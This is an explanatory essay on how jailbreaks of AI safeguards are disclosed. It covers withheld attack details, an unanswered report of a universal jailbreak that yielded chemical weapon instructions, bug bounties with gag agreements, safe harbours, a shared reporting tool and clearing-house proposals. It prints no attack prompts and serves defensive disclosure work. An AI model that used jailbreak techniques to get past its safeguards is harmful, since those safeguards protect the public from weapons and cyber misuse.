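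The companies were still working on countermeasures when the paper came out. They had six weeks to understand the attack and prepare, but the institute did not wait for a complete repair, which might never have come. It relied on the missing details to hold attackers back, and says that rebuilding the attack would take substantial further research. It does not estimate how long that research would take. An estimate would be useful because AI models have already made it much quicker to turn a description of a software flaw into an exploit.

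*ADVERSA* (2026) tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It names the general approaches that worked, which were already in the literature, but withholds the exact prompts and the descriptions of two of the test objectives. Other researchers can ask the author for the withheld material. The author notified none of the three companies, because the tests had found no new technical vulnerability.

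Publishing the general approaches seems right, since attackers could already read about them. The decision not to tell the companies is harder to defend. The author withheld the prompts because their exact wording could help an attacker, but developers could have used the same wording to block the prompts and test a fix. The companies may have known about the approaches without knowing that they still worked on these models. Developers have limited time for reports, and one about a familiar weakness might have told them little, but the author could have sent three short emails and let the companies decide.

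Companies sometimes make serious repairs even when no one publishes the attack. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes how the institute also tests safeguards privately with Anthropic and OpenAI. CyberScoop reports that government testers found a jailbreak so severe that Anthropic restructured its whole safeguard system rather than patch it. This is a counterexample to Schneier's claim that companies act only when researchers publish. But a government institute that works closely with a company has much more influence over it than an unknown person who reports a jailbreak.

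### Outsiders who want to report an attack

An ordinary researcher may not be able to follow the institute's example. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from whatever disclosure programmes they have. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. Companies may stay silent partly because they fear lawsuits, since a record that they knew about a danger could later help someone sue them.

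OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But participants have to sign agreements that forbid them to discuss their findings without permission, and Anthropic's agreement applies even to jailbreaks the company has fixed. If an attack works on several companies' models, the finder may not be free to warn the others. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can submit a report, tell other affected developers, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. But this programme doesn't pay, and it covers only cyber jailbreaks.

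Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, so he knows these problems firsthand but may also benefit if companies commission more outside testing.

Researchers may also fear punishment, because asking a model for harmful output usually breaks the developer's terms of use. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed that developers open broad disclosure programmes with a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to take action against researchers who act in good faith and follow published rules. Such a promise in effect makes outsiders authorised red teamers with standing rules of engagement. The paper also called for a standard report form and a shared system for sending each report to everyone affected.

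A safe harbour could protect someone who collects weapons recipes and claims to be doing research. A developer can reduce that risk by protecting only people who report promptly and don't pass on what they extract. A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it, so a researcher who tries one attack on five companies' models needs five of them, and a prosecutor could still bring charges.

Part of the shared reporting system now exists. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, July 2026) announced FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that lets anyone send one report to several recipients. At launch it was still a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports. One recipient is CERT, which already handles reports of software flaws. CMU, the American university that houses CERT, says its experts will review each report and, if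 it merits action, arrange disclosure with the affected developers.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would grade each jailbreak by a public standard, tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once, and help the finder publish after an embargo. Developers currently grade reports about their own models, and they have a reason to call a serious jailbreak minor.

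Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* covers joint advice from the AI Security Institute and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Both organisations favour public programmes for reporting ways around safeguards, but warn that sorting the reports could take a lot of work. They advise developers to fix known weaknesses before inviting the public to look for more.

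Telling more companies also makes a leak more likely. If each recipient has an independent 2% chance of leaking an attack during an embargo, ten recipients have an 18% chance of at least one leak. Telling only one keeps the risk at 2% but leaves the other nine unable to prepare. A clearing house could reduce the risk by testing the attack itself, then sending the full prompt only to developers whose models it breaks and a general description to the rest.
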